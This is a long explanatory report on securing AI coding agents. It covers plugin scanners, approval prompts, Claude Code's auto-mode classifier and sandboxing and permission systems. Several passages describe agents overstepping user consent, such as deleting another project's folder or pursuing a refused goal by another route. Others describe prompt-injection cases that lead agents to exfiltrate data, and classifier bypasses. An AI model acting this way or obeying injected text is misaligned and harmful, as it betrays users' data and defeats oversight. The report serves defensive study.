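Harmless skills may also be easier to identify in a real registry than in a test. The *MALSKILLS* scanner wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless skills in its benchmark, which were popular ones from ClawHub. At that rate, it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms among the 150,108 skills that Wang and colleagues scanned. It flagged only 620, and manual review confirmed 400 of them as malicious.

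If a registry automatically blocked everything the detector flagged in the example, it would remove about 13 harmless skills for every malicious one. Automatic blocking makes more sense when the evidence is strong, such as a match with known malware. ClawHub takes this approach, blocking malicious skills and labelling suspicious ones. But in May the suspicious group contained 37.8% of all skills, so the label gives users little help in choosing.

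It is more reasonable for an individual owner to reject every flagged skill, since another skill often does the same job. In the example, a clean result lowers the chance that a skill is malicious from 0.16% to about 0.005%, or to about 0.02% with the 87% detection rate for real attacks.

A registry can reduce false alarms by using a quick scan to choose which skills to test in a sandbox. Pandey and colleagues note that the large sandbox study did this and ran only 4,287 of its 98,380 skills. About 3.7% of those proved malicious. If the detector in the example kept its error rates on such a group, about 65% of its alarms would be correct. That figure is optimistic because harmless skills that look suspicious probably cause more false alarms. The sandbox also never tests attacks that the first scan misses.

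People then have to review what remains. At ten minutes each, the 2,152 flagged skills in the example would take one person about nine working weeks, which a large registry could manage. Deciding which skills are malicious may be harder, since many cases in the review by Etteib and colleagues were disputed. Their study reports that 83% of its alarms were correct, but that figure excludes the disputed cases and 80 offensive security tools. Of all 359 skills reviewed, 36% were confirmed malicious.

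## Do approval prompts keep the user in control?

Once a plugin has passed the scanners, many agents ask the user for approval before they act and rely on the user to stop harmful actions. Users approve nearly all of these requests, and in a test with more than a thousand people, they approved most of the clearly dangerous ones too. They refuse more often when a request covers a whole plan or spells out the consequences of an action. Anthropic and OpenAI now also offer a second model that decides in the user's place.

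### What users can approve

Under the strictest arrangement, the agent asks the user before each action. Claude Code originally did this by default for every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 agent systems in commercial or public use had some form of approval during a task. It also notes that a single request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts.

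The agent can instead write a plan and wait for the user to accept it. The user then approves many actions with one decision, but makes that decision before the agent has run into any problems the plan doesn't address.

"Always allow" gives an agent lasting permission that is often much broader than the request that prompted it. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Options, Not Clicks* that with MCP tools, this permission usually covers the tool whatever the parameters. A user who chooses "always allow" so that a search tool can look for prices in a sales folder also lets it search the whole home directory. Wang and colleagues add that these permissions accumulate, and that no agent they examined has a principled way to reduce them.

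Users can also turn the prompts off altogether. Claude Code's auto mode is a compromise in which a language-model classifier reviews the riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic reviewers that gave them little insight or control.

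Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. It is the default on every plan from version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A stranger's project cannot switch the checks off through its settings file. If the file contains that setting, the session starts with manual prompts.

### What a prompt leaves out

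A prompt normally shows the text of a command, not its effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

Even a user who reads every word of an approval prompt may see nothing to object to, because the text of a command may not reveal everything it will change. In a case from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), the user asked Claude Code to deploy a project by running a certain program. The program deployed the project but also replaced the contents of a source file with a comment. Auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested. The paper proposes running the command in a sandbox first and giving the approver a short report of what it changes. With that report, the approver blocked the command, and the agent copied the files itself. The typical report was under one kilobyte, compared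 with about 62 kilobytes for the full record of the run.

Approval prompts also leave out what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A hostile note from a supplier leads the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file would refuse.

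### How often people refuse

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Most commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless.

Many users change their settings so that the agent needs approval less often. In June 2026, about half of command-line Claude Code users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any script in a language such as Python, which comes close to allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with no permission checks.

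To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused six commands that the classifier allowed, so adding a human check after the classifier would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

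Approval fatigue, the loss of attention after many similar prompts, made the testers worse at catching dangerous commands. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But fatigue cannot be the main reason they missed so many, because even fresh testers approved about five in six.

Anthropic sells the product that did well in this study, and published the results to justify changing its default. The testers worked in a supplied environment with none of their own files at risk, and may have assumed that nothing in a paid study could do real damage. Someone guarding their own company's database would probably check the prompts more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't report how it decided when to show the dangerous prompt. People who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so part of the decline may reflect which people were still being tested by then.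 Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant prompts don't make people behave safely, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the classifier.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work, and because a model graded the sessions.

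Independent surveys found similar habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% had become less careful over time and 20.6% approved by default. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so their actual habits are probably worse.

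Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not always review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Code review does not make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

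Developers who knew of security incidents approved actions without close review more often than developers who knew of none, probably because heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more prompts. The result is little evidence that awareness training alone would fix the problem.

### How Claude Code's classifier decides

Most actions in auto mode never reach the classifier. Anthropic's description of the design divides them into three tiers:

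- Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check, as do actions covered by narrow rules the user has set.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review them later through version control.
- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere.

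The classifier works in two stages. The first quickly decides whether to allow an action, and leans towards blocking. If it blocks the action, the second stage reasons through the same material and makes the final decision. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But on a separate set of 52 real actions that went too far, adding the second stage raised the share the classifier missed from 6.6% to 17%.

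When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue its way past the check. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, where prompt injections usually arrive. If the agent follows an instruction on a web page to send a password file to an outside address, the classifier receives the tool call that sends the file but not the page. A separate program scans tool results for injections and adds a warning to the agent's context.

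With this design, if the user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent tries to cancel a particular job number, the classifier cannot distinguish a number found in a search from one the agent made up.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, one user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change, and the classifier counted this as consent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes systems.

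The perfect score in the 720-attempt prompt injection test described earlier is weaker evidence for the classifier than it seems. The latest Claude models let through only 0.09% of the attacks on average even without auto mode, so the classifier had almost nothing to catch. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tested with Codex's own automatic reviewer, let through 5.83%. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the researcher Rehberger reported later in August getting past auto mode in three or four of every five runs, depending on the set-up, but cautioned that the samples were small.

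### Miss rates from 6% to 98%

The first independent test of auto mode found that it missed 81% of unauthorised actions, compared with the 17% Anthropic had published in March. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests for routine work on software and servers. Each request made the user's goal clear but was vague about which items the agent could touch, how many, or how much risk was acceptable. The researchers judged whether each of the 253 actions that changed something was authorised.

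Li and colleagues replayed 50 real sessions from six developers through auto mode, looking for 291 points where the agent had gone beyond what the user had earlier agreed to.

| Test | What the classifier had to catch | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Anthropic | Clearly dangerous commands from the study with hired testers | 11% |
| Anthropic | 52 real actions that went too far | 17% |
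| Ji and colleagues | Unauthorised actions after vague requests | 81% |
| Li and colleagues | 291 steps beyond the user's earlier consent | 98% |

The miss rate rises as the danger becomes less obvious from the command itself. Anthropic took its 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. Because a person had noticed each of these actions, they may be easier to catch than average. The sample is also small, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

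Part of the 81% comes from actions the classifier never received. In the test by Ji and colleagues, 36.8% of all changes were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check. When the usual command for a clean-up task was missing, the agent often edited the underlying files directly and got the same result.

But this explains only a small part of the gap, because the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did examine. It blocked 31.9% of the authorised actions and 29.7% of the unauthorised ones, so its decisions on these vague requests were no better than chance.

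Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figure to a different workload and don't see it as a contradiction. That is fair, since few users give only vague instructions. But they directly test the weakness Anthropic found in its own misses, which is trouble working out what the user has agreed to.

The 98% figure comes from an even stricter standard. In one session, an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another. Auto mode treated this as an ordinary file operation, but Li and colleagues counted it as a step beyond the user's consent. Many such steps may be harmless. Li and colleagues' own permission tool caught 278 of the 291 violations, but it defines a violation the same way the test does.

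Anthropic has improved the classifier since most of these tests were run. The classifier now receives more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier in a two-week trial, and the changes that followed cut its miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks from 12% to 7%.

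### Experiments with better prompts and rules

If people click "always allow" mainly to get rid of prompts, a narrower version of that button could limit the damage. Li and colleagues built ConLeash, a tool that offers standing permissions of different scopes, such as one file or one folder, and asks again when the agent goes outside them. They tested it with 16 people, 13 of whom said they used "always allow" just to dismiss prompts. Participants chose a narrow standing permission in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% for the usual broad one. Existing permissions then covered 41.9% of tool calls, which therefore needed no prompt. The sample is tiny, and the comparison measured which buttons people chose, not whether they stopped more harm. Still, the study suggests that prompts can be reduced without widening permissions.

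Hossain and colleagues tested whether people decide better when they know more. They divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt, and each person judged six harmless and six harmful requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
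| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information roughly halved harmful approvals and only slightly reduced harmless ones. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Stating the consequence worked better than showing a plain log, but that difference could be due to chance.

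The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer. That is acceptable for 12 decisions, but a developer who faces hundreds would probably stop reading the prompts. Half the requests in the study were harmful, which would keep participants alert, so the experiment does not show how well the prompts would work after a week of harmless requests.

Users might avoid the problem by setting rules before the agent starts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group decided whether to approve each action. A second group decided only on the actions that a model passed on to them, which included all seven that went beyond the task. The third group started by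 choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

The group with rules did worst. It blocked about 40% of the seven unwanted actions, compared with 59.6% in the group asked to approve every action and 53.9% in the group with a model. This was because people postponed most of the decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about.

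Of 35 people, 23 chose "ask" for reading private data, although the assigned task didn't involve it and "never" would not have interfered. They could not have known this when they set the rule, and the four categories were too broad to allow much precision. The rules that decided an action in advance worked as intended, and "never" automatically blocked 31 unwanted actions. People in all three groups felt about equally in control, so a user's confidence in a permission system is a poor guide to how well it protects them.

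### When people do say no

Other evidence suggests that human approval has some use, despite the results from the hired testers. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of single permission requests, so they are not approving plans by reflex. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous.

In Yan's study, people asked to approve every action blocked about 60% of the unwanted ones, more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers. The study's prompts described each action in plain language, and unwanted actions were common. People were also selective, with only 4 of 34 refusing an unnecessary call to the airport but 27 refusing a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

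How often an agent asks matters too, though perhaps less than what it asks. The second group in Yan's study had 10 prompts instead of 18 and was no better at blocking unwanted actions. The decline Anthropic measured appeared over much longer sessions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests. An agent that asks about everything makes these requests harder to notice among routine ones.

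Some users keep control by stepping in while the agent works. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions showing that experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting works when an agent goes off course slowly, but a deletion may finish before anyone can react.

Wang and colleagues argue that no model can replace the user entirely, because only the user knows what they meant and an attacker might also deceive the reviewing model. They also report that, as of April 2026, none of the 21 systems they examined left safety decisions to a model alone. That finding is now dated, because Claude Code's default leaves most of these decisions to its classifier. The argument about intent holds up better, because the classifier did no better than chance on vague requests, which a short question to the user could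 clarify. The classifier is the better choice for catching obvious dangers in a long session, though Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Refusing a request stops one action, but the agent may also pursue the same goal in another way that needs no approval. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex while fixing a program. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner could not tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals.

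## How much do sandboxes and enforced permission limits help?

If the operating system denies an agent access to a file, no command the agent runs can open it, whereas an agent that refuses one request to open the file may still open it in response to another. In tests, systems that enforce permission limits stopped about 40% to 97% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. They are least effective against attacks that use something the agent needs for its work, such as email.

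### Limits outside the model

Warnings, checklists and approval classifiers rely on a language model to recognise a harmful action, and approval prompts rely on a person. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where both the model and the person fail. It assumes that any agent will eventually read something that turns it malicious and can then mount sophisticated attacks on whatever confines it. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, but a limit that holds against such an agent also holds against an honest mistake.

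ClawLess applies its rules to system calls, the requests every program makes to the operating system to open a file, use the network or start another program. An agent can phrase a command in many ways, but every way of reading a file ends in one of a small and stable set of system calls. Rules in the harness cover less because they check tool calls, and a script makes none once it is running.

### Judging a command by its text

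The code that checks OpenClaw's commands against an approved list accounts for 77 of the 470 advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues analysed. They trace these flaws to the assumption that software can determine what a command will do from its text. The shell interprets the text before it runs anything, and the program it starts may start others, so what runs can differ from what OpenClaw approved. In late February, OpenClaw's developers fixed three such flaws within three days, treating them as separate bugs.

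A longer list of forbidden commands would not solve this. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend that the filter interpret a command as the shell would and reject anything it can't interpret. Alternatively, OpenClaw could start approved programs directly, without a shell. That is simpler and less error-prone, but the agent could no longer combine commands, which is much of what makes a shell useful.

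A limit enforced by the operating system doesn't depend on interpreting a command's text, so it also works against commands nobody anticipated. A text filter can still catch an agent's common accidental mistakes, but it is a poor barrier against someone trying to get around it. More than a quarter of the 290 reports of damaged files described earlier involved a similar gap, in which the harness restricted its own file tools but not the shell.

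### A container is only as strict as its settings

Another 39 OpenClaw advisories concern containers, including two rated critical and 14 rated high. OpenClaw passed container settings to Docker without checking them. Its developers had assumed that only the operator would write these settings, but a malicious plugin, an altered configuration file or the agent itself could also change them. Some of the settings give the container access to the host's files or network. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that OpenClaw relied on Docker's defaults for isolation and never enforced it itself. The fix for one of these flaws added 691 lines of code and removed six, so there had been almost no checking before.

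A sandbox's settings therefore need protection from the agent inside it. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, reports that Codex's sandbox keeps a project's Git history and the agent's configuration folders read-only even when the agent can write to the rest of the project. This makes it harder for an agent to delete the project's history or plant instructions for later sessions. Another agent, Hermes, has no sandbox when it runs commands locally.

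The type of barrier matters too. An ordinary Docker container shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. Google's gVisor places a second kernel between the container and the host, and a virtual machine has its own complete kernel. Lu and colleagues count 37 published flaws in Docker over ten years and only one in gVisor. Five of the Docker flaws have severity scores above 9 out of 10. Docker is far more widely used and studied, so these counts probably exaggerate the difference in security. Virtual machines isolate programs well, but they make it harder for an agent to work with files and programs on the owner's computer.

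### Five layers

The simplest layer of isolation is a separate user account for the agent, with no access to the owner's files. A separate machine isolates the agent more, because malware that breaks out of the agent's account still has to reach the owner's computer over a network.

Within that account, file permissions can make the project folder writable, the agent's settings read-only and everything else inaccessible. Locking the memory files too would prevent false entries, but the agent could no longer learn from its work. The same conflict appeared in the file-protection test on CIK-Bench.

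A network allowlist permits connections only to listed addresses. It has to apply to every program the agent starts, because a rule in the agent's web-browsing tool doesn't restrict scripts the agent runs.

A separate program can hold credentials so that the agent can't read them. For example, the agent asks this program to upload a file, and the program adds the key to the request. ClawLess has a permission for this called *Visible*, which lets an agent refer to a credential without reading it. A stolen token is also much less useful to an attacker if the online service issues tokens that expire within minutes and cover only one task.

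The last layer is a separate list of permissions for each plugin, so that installing an email plugin doesn't let a weather plugin send email.

| Layer | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account or machine | Reading the owner's passwords, erasing the home folder | Misuse of anything the owner shares with the agent, including online accounts |
| File limits | Damage outside the project, changes to the agent's settings | Damage to files the task needs |
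| Network allowlist | Downloading malware, sending data to an attacker's server | Sending data through an approved service |
| Credentials held elsewhere | Copying a key for later use | Misusing the key through the program that holds it |
| Permission list for each plugin | A weather skill that sends email | An email skill that sends the wrong email |

### A poisoned skill that looks for a key

Suppose an owner installs a skill that turns notes into a weekly report, uploads it to cloud storage and emails it to a manager. A script in the skill also looks for the cloud storage key and tries to send it to an attacker's server. Nothing prevents this on a standard OpenClaw installation.

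If the agent has its own account, the script can't open the key in the owner's home folder. But the agent needs a key to upload the report, so the owner may well have put a copy in the agent's account, where the script can read it. File limits have the same weakness, because they must let the agent read any file it needs.

A network allowlist stops the script from connecting to the attacker's server, though the script can still read the key. But the email service has to be on the list, so the attacker can use the skill's instructions to tell the agent to include the contents of a "configuration file" in the report and send a copy to another address.

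If a separate program holds the key, the script can't steal it. The attacker can still ask the agent for the notes and have it use the key through that program, for instance to delete stored files if the key's permissions allow it. This is the confused deputy problem again, and narrow credentials only limit the damage.

A permission list stops the email only if the list is specific enough. The skill legitimately sends email, so general permission to send email also permits the theft. Allowing the manager as the only recipient would block it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) likewise notes that if a sandbox leaves outgoing mail open, an injected instruction can send sensitive data in a plausible message.

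Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested a similar case, in which a coding agent had to upload a status report while an injected instruction tried to add a secret to it. In two sets of tests, with 110 and 300 runs, they checked what the receiving server got. A strict sandbox with no network access prevented all observed harm but also blocked the uploads. When a program outside the sandbox sent approved requests on the agent's behalf, the uploads worked, but secrets reached the server too. The program checked where each request was going, but that check couldn't determine whether the contents should go there.

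Singh and Srinivasa then blocked any request that contained a complete line from a protected file. Legitimate uploads still worked, but two attacks in the larger set still sent out a secret in a slightly different form. Like a command filter, the check depended on recognising text. The study is small and used one model, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

*ClawLess* proposes a stricter rule, under which an agent can no longer send anything out once it has read a sensitive file. This would stop the theft in the example, whatever form the data took. It would also stop an email assistant from replying to any message it had treated as sensitive, so the rule suits agents that can finish communicating before they open private data. The paper presents a design but reports no tests of how well it works.

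### What skills declare and what they do

Permission lists for skills need an accurate account of what each skill does, and existing skills rarely provide one. The skill format has an optional field for listing tools, but in Claude Code this field only lets the listed tools run without confirmation. The agent can still call every other tool.

Pandey and colleagues compared this field with what each skill's files could make an agent do. Of 6,061 skills with a readable header, only 770 (12.7%) declared any tools. Of those, 457 (59%) left out at least one type of action their files supported, most often running shell commands or using the network. On ClawHub, 88% of declarations were incomplete, compared with 31% on skillsmp. In addition, 304 skills listed tools they didn't need, which removes confirmation prompts for no benefit.

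The field has no term for reading passwords or other credentials, although 397 of the 6,309 skills in the full sample appeared able both to read credentials and to use the network. The exact shares are uncertain because Pandey and colleagues used a language model to infer these abilities and their company makes the scanner. Even so, the gap is large enough that a harness could not simply start enforcing the existing declarations. Doing so would break many legitimate skills, and nearly nine in ten have no declarations to enforce.

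### SkillGuard and SkillScope

In SkillGuard, the Android-style system mentioned earlier, each skill comes with a list of permissions, such as reading files or posting data to the web. The harness checks every tool call against the list. Because a single shell command can do many things, a second language model reads the command and the scripts it refers to and works out which permissions they need. This check again relies on the code's text, so it could miss a script that hides what it does.

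Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on 50 skills from *Skill-Inject*, each with one obvious attack and one that blended into the skill's instructions. The table shows the results without and with SkillGuard. The task completion figures are from the runs with blended attacks.

| Agent and model | Blended attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
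| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 70.7% → 70.7% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

The improvement for Claude Code is one attack in each column and could be due to chance. In all the tests, SkillGuard automatically approved any request that a user would normally have to confirm. Pan and colleagues say the results understate the protection because real users could refuse. Users rarely refuse requests, though, so the difference would probably be small.

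Most of the attacks that got through used permissions the skill had declared. One told an email skill to forward the whole inbox to an outside address "for monitoring", which takes the same permissions as sending a normal message. Another made a document skill replace politically sensitive words, which only required permission to read and write files. Pan and colleagues suggest limiting each skill to named web addresses. That would stop a document skill from contacting an attacker's server, but it wouldn't stop an email skill from forwarding the inbox, because wanted and unwanted messages go through the same email service.

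A fixed list also stays the same whatever the user asks for. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that tracks hours of concentrated work. When a user asks for a graph of the past week, the skill also sends the report to an outside Telegram account and collects the computer's network settings and command history. Sending a report might be reasonable for another request, so whether the action is excessive depends on the task.

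SkillScope maps a skill's instructions and code as a graph of actions, then runs the skill on realistic requests it generates. It counts a suspicious action as excessive if the request didn't authorise it, or if the user still gets what they asked for when it runs the skill again without that action. It found excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 public skills, nearly 10%. The count includes excess permissions caused by carelessness as well as malice.

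SkillScope then rewrites the skill so that the excessive actions run only when a task requires them. In a test on 95 skills, this reduced the number of excessive actions that occurred from 472 to 54, or by 89%. The 472 exclude 35 others that SkillScope had missed. If those still occurred, the reduction would be about 82%. The rewritten skills also worked in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and the coding agent Trae, with reductions between 86% and 90%.

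SkillScope adds some limits as written instructions, which agents sometimes overlooked in long skills. It is therefore better at removing unnecessary behaviour from benign skills than at confining malicious ones.

### Rules for each tool call

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) can restrict which tools an agent calls and what each call contains. In one example from the paper, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a certain email. A language model writes a policy that at first allows only a search for that email. The email contains a request to send a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools to read mail and post to Slack. After the agent looks up the account name, the policy narrows to allow Slack messages only to that account. If one of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox, the call fails because no rule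 permits it.

The model that writes the policy can also fall for an injection, so ordinary code checks each change. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, Progent applies a new policy *P*′ automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether a change to the agent's permissions would allow anything new. If it would, the change needs approval. In one benchmark, only 6% of changes needed approval, which is far fewer decisions than an agent that asks before every action would require.

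That benchmark, AgentDojo, covers banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, with injections hidden in the tools' output. Progent lowered the attack success rate for GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as without Progent. With Claude Sonnet 4, which resists attacks better, the rate on AgentDojo fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. Three attacks designed to manipulate the policy updates raised the attack success rate only slightly.

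The formal guarantee doesn't fully explain these low rates, because the main tests automatically approved every expansion, which lets the policy grow without limit. The results suggest that the model writing the policy rarely added the tools an attacker needed. When a careful person reviewed the policies, the rate fell to zero, but this assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, which most users lack.

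Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate ones. This matters for plugins because a plugin's author chooses both its name and its description. Shi and colleagues also left out two AgentDojo attacks that only steered the agent towards a different hotel. Progent cannot stop such attacks because the user did ask the agent to book a hotel.

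CaMeL, published by Google DeepMind in 2025, prevents untrusted text from changing an agent's plan. It builds on Willison's idea of two models. One model reads only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. The other reads emails and web pages but cannot call tools, and returns only values such as a date or an address. An interpreter runs the program, labels each value with its source and checks the labels before each tool call. A rule can therefore allow email in general but forbid sending a value from a private file to a stranger.

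*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than three simpler defences, including one that removes tools the task doesn't seem to need. The paper also extends CaMeL's design to groups of agents, where an injection can pass from one agent to the next. CaMeL's rules apply to only one step at a time, but *CaMeLoT* (2026) supports rules about a whole run, including that something must eventually happen.

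A third successor, TACIT, checks the agent's program before it runs and lets the agent use more of a programming language than CaMeL does. Its paper, *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), points out that data loses CaMeL's protective labels when it leaves the interpreter and enters the model's conversation, for example in a summary.

### What confinement costs

Confining an agent can make it fail at tasks it would otherwise complete. Under Singh and Srinivasa's strict sandbox, the agent completed 6 of 8 harmless tasks in one set and 12 of 24 in the other. *Permission Denied* (2026) cites the AgentDyn benchmark, in which some defences with low attack success rates also blocked a lot of legitimate work.

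How many legitimate tasks agents can still complete depends on how closely the limits fit the task. When Wu and colleagues deleted the excessive actions from skills, agents completed 144 of 249 legitimate tasks, because an action that is excessive for one request may be necessary for another. With SkillScope's conditional limits, they completed all 249. SkillGuard's entire drop in completed tasks came from Codex, which completed 32 of 41 with it and 40 without it. Pan and colleagues suggest that the permission lists sometimes omitted an intermediate step that Codex needed.

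These defenses also differ in how much computing they require. SkillGuard used 24.7% more tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) on average. It nearly doubled Codex's running time because Codex looked for other ways to proceed after a refusal, but it shortened Claude Code's by 43% because Claude Code tended to stop. SkillScope needs about 47,000 tokens per skill, but a registry can run the analysis once for all users. *Permission Denied* reports that CaMeL has a token overhead of 2.8 times and lowers task success by several percentage points.

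CaMeL becomes more cumbersome when an agent operates a computer by clicking and typing, because the plan has to allow for whatever may appear on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), such plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with five for AgentDojo tasks.

Somebody also has to write the permission limits. For SkillGuard, two researchers read each skill and agreed on its permissions, which averaged 7.4 per skill. Few owners would review every plugin this way, and a list supplied by the plugin's author is only as trustworthy as the author. Progent reduces the effort by having a model write the rules, but its version for people who can't change an agent's code does not cover the agent's built-in tools. A separate account and a restricted folder take some effort to set up but don't require the owner to understand each skill.

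All the attack success rates in this section come from benchmarks or small laboratory tests, and most of the attacks were not designed to defeat the particular defence. Evidence from real software is less direct. The OpenClaw advisories document flaws in a widely used product, and the surveys by Pandey and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues examined public skills, but none of these sources compares the losses of confined and unconfined agents in daily use. The closest evidence is the collection of 290 damage reports, in which file limits could have prevented much of the harm outside the project if the agent had no other way to reach the files.

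## What should operators and vendors do first, and who is responsible?

Sandboxes and permission limits protect only the people who use them, and most owners have to turn them on themselves. Government agencies, security volunteers and OpenClaw's developers give similar advice, which is to start the agent with very little access and add more later. They disagree about how safe the software should be by default.

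### The six-agency guidance

The main official guidance comes from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA (2026), one of the partners, announced it on 30 April. The agencies wrote it for governments, critical infrastructure operators and companies. They sort the risks into five groups and illustrate each with an invented case.

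| Risk group | What goes wrong | The agencies' example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more rights than its work needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, then changes contracts and approves payments |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is weak, for instance because it checks permissions only at start-up | A customer-support agent keeps relying on an old permission check after an attacker has taken over its scheduling component |
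| Behaviour | The agent acts in a way nobody intended | An insider asks a patching agent to "clean up" the firewall logs as well, and it deletes them |
| Structure | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | One agent invents an answer and other agents accept it as fact |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out which decision caused the harm | Several agents together approve a wrong payment, and each log covers only part of the process |

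The groups overlap. The patching agent, for example, could delete the logs only because it had write access to the whole file system.

The agencies recommend giving an agent credentials for one important action at a time and having them expire afterwards. Agents should never be able to change their own privileges. Organisations should keep a list of approved third-party tools and versions and recheck it regularly. They should introduce agents in stages, isolate the riskier ones and keep logs where agents cannot alter them. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

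The strictest rule is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out an assistant with access to a normal mailbox. The rule is also easy to misapply, because a harmless-sounding task such as summarising email can involve giving the agent dangerous access. It works only if organisations judge the risk by everything the agent can access.

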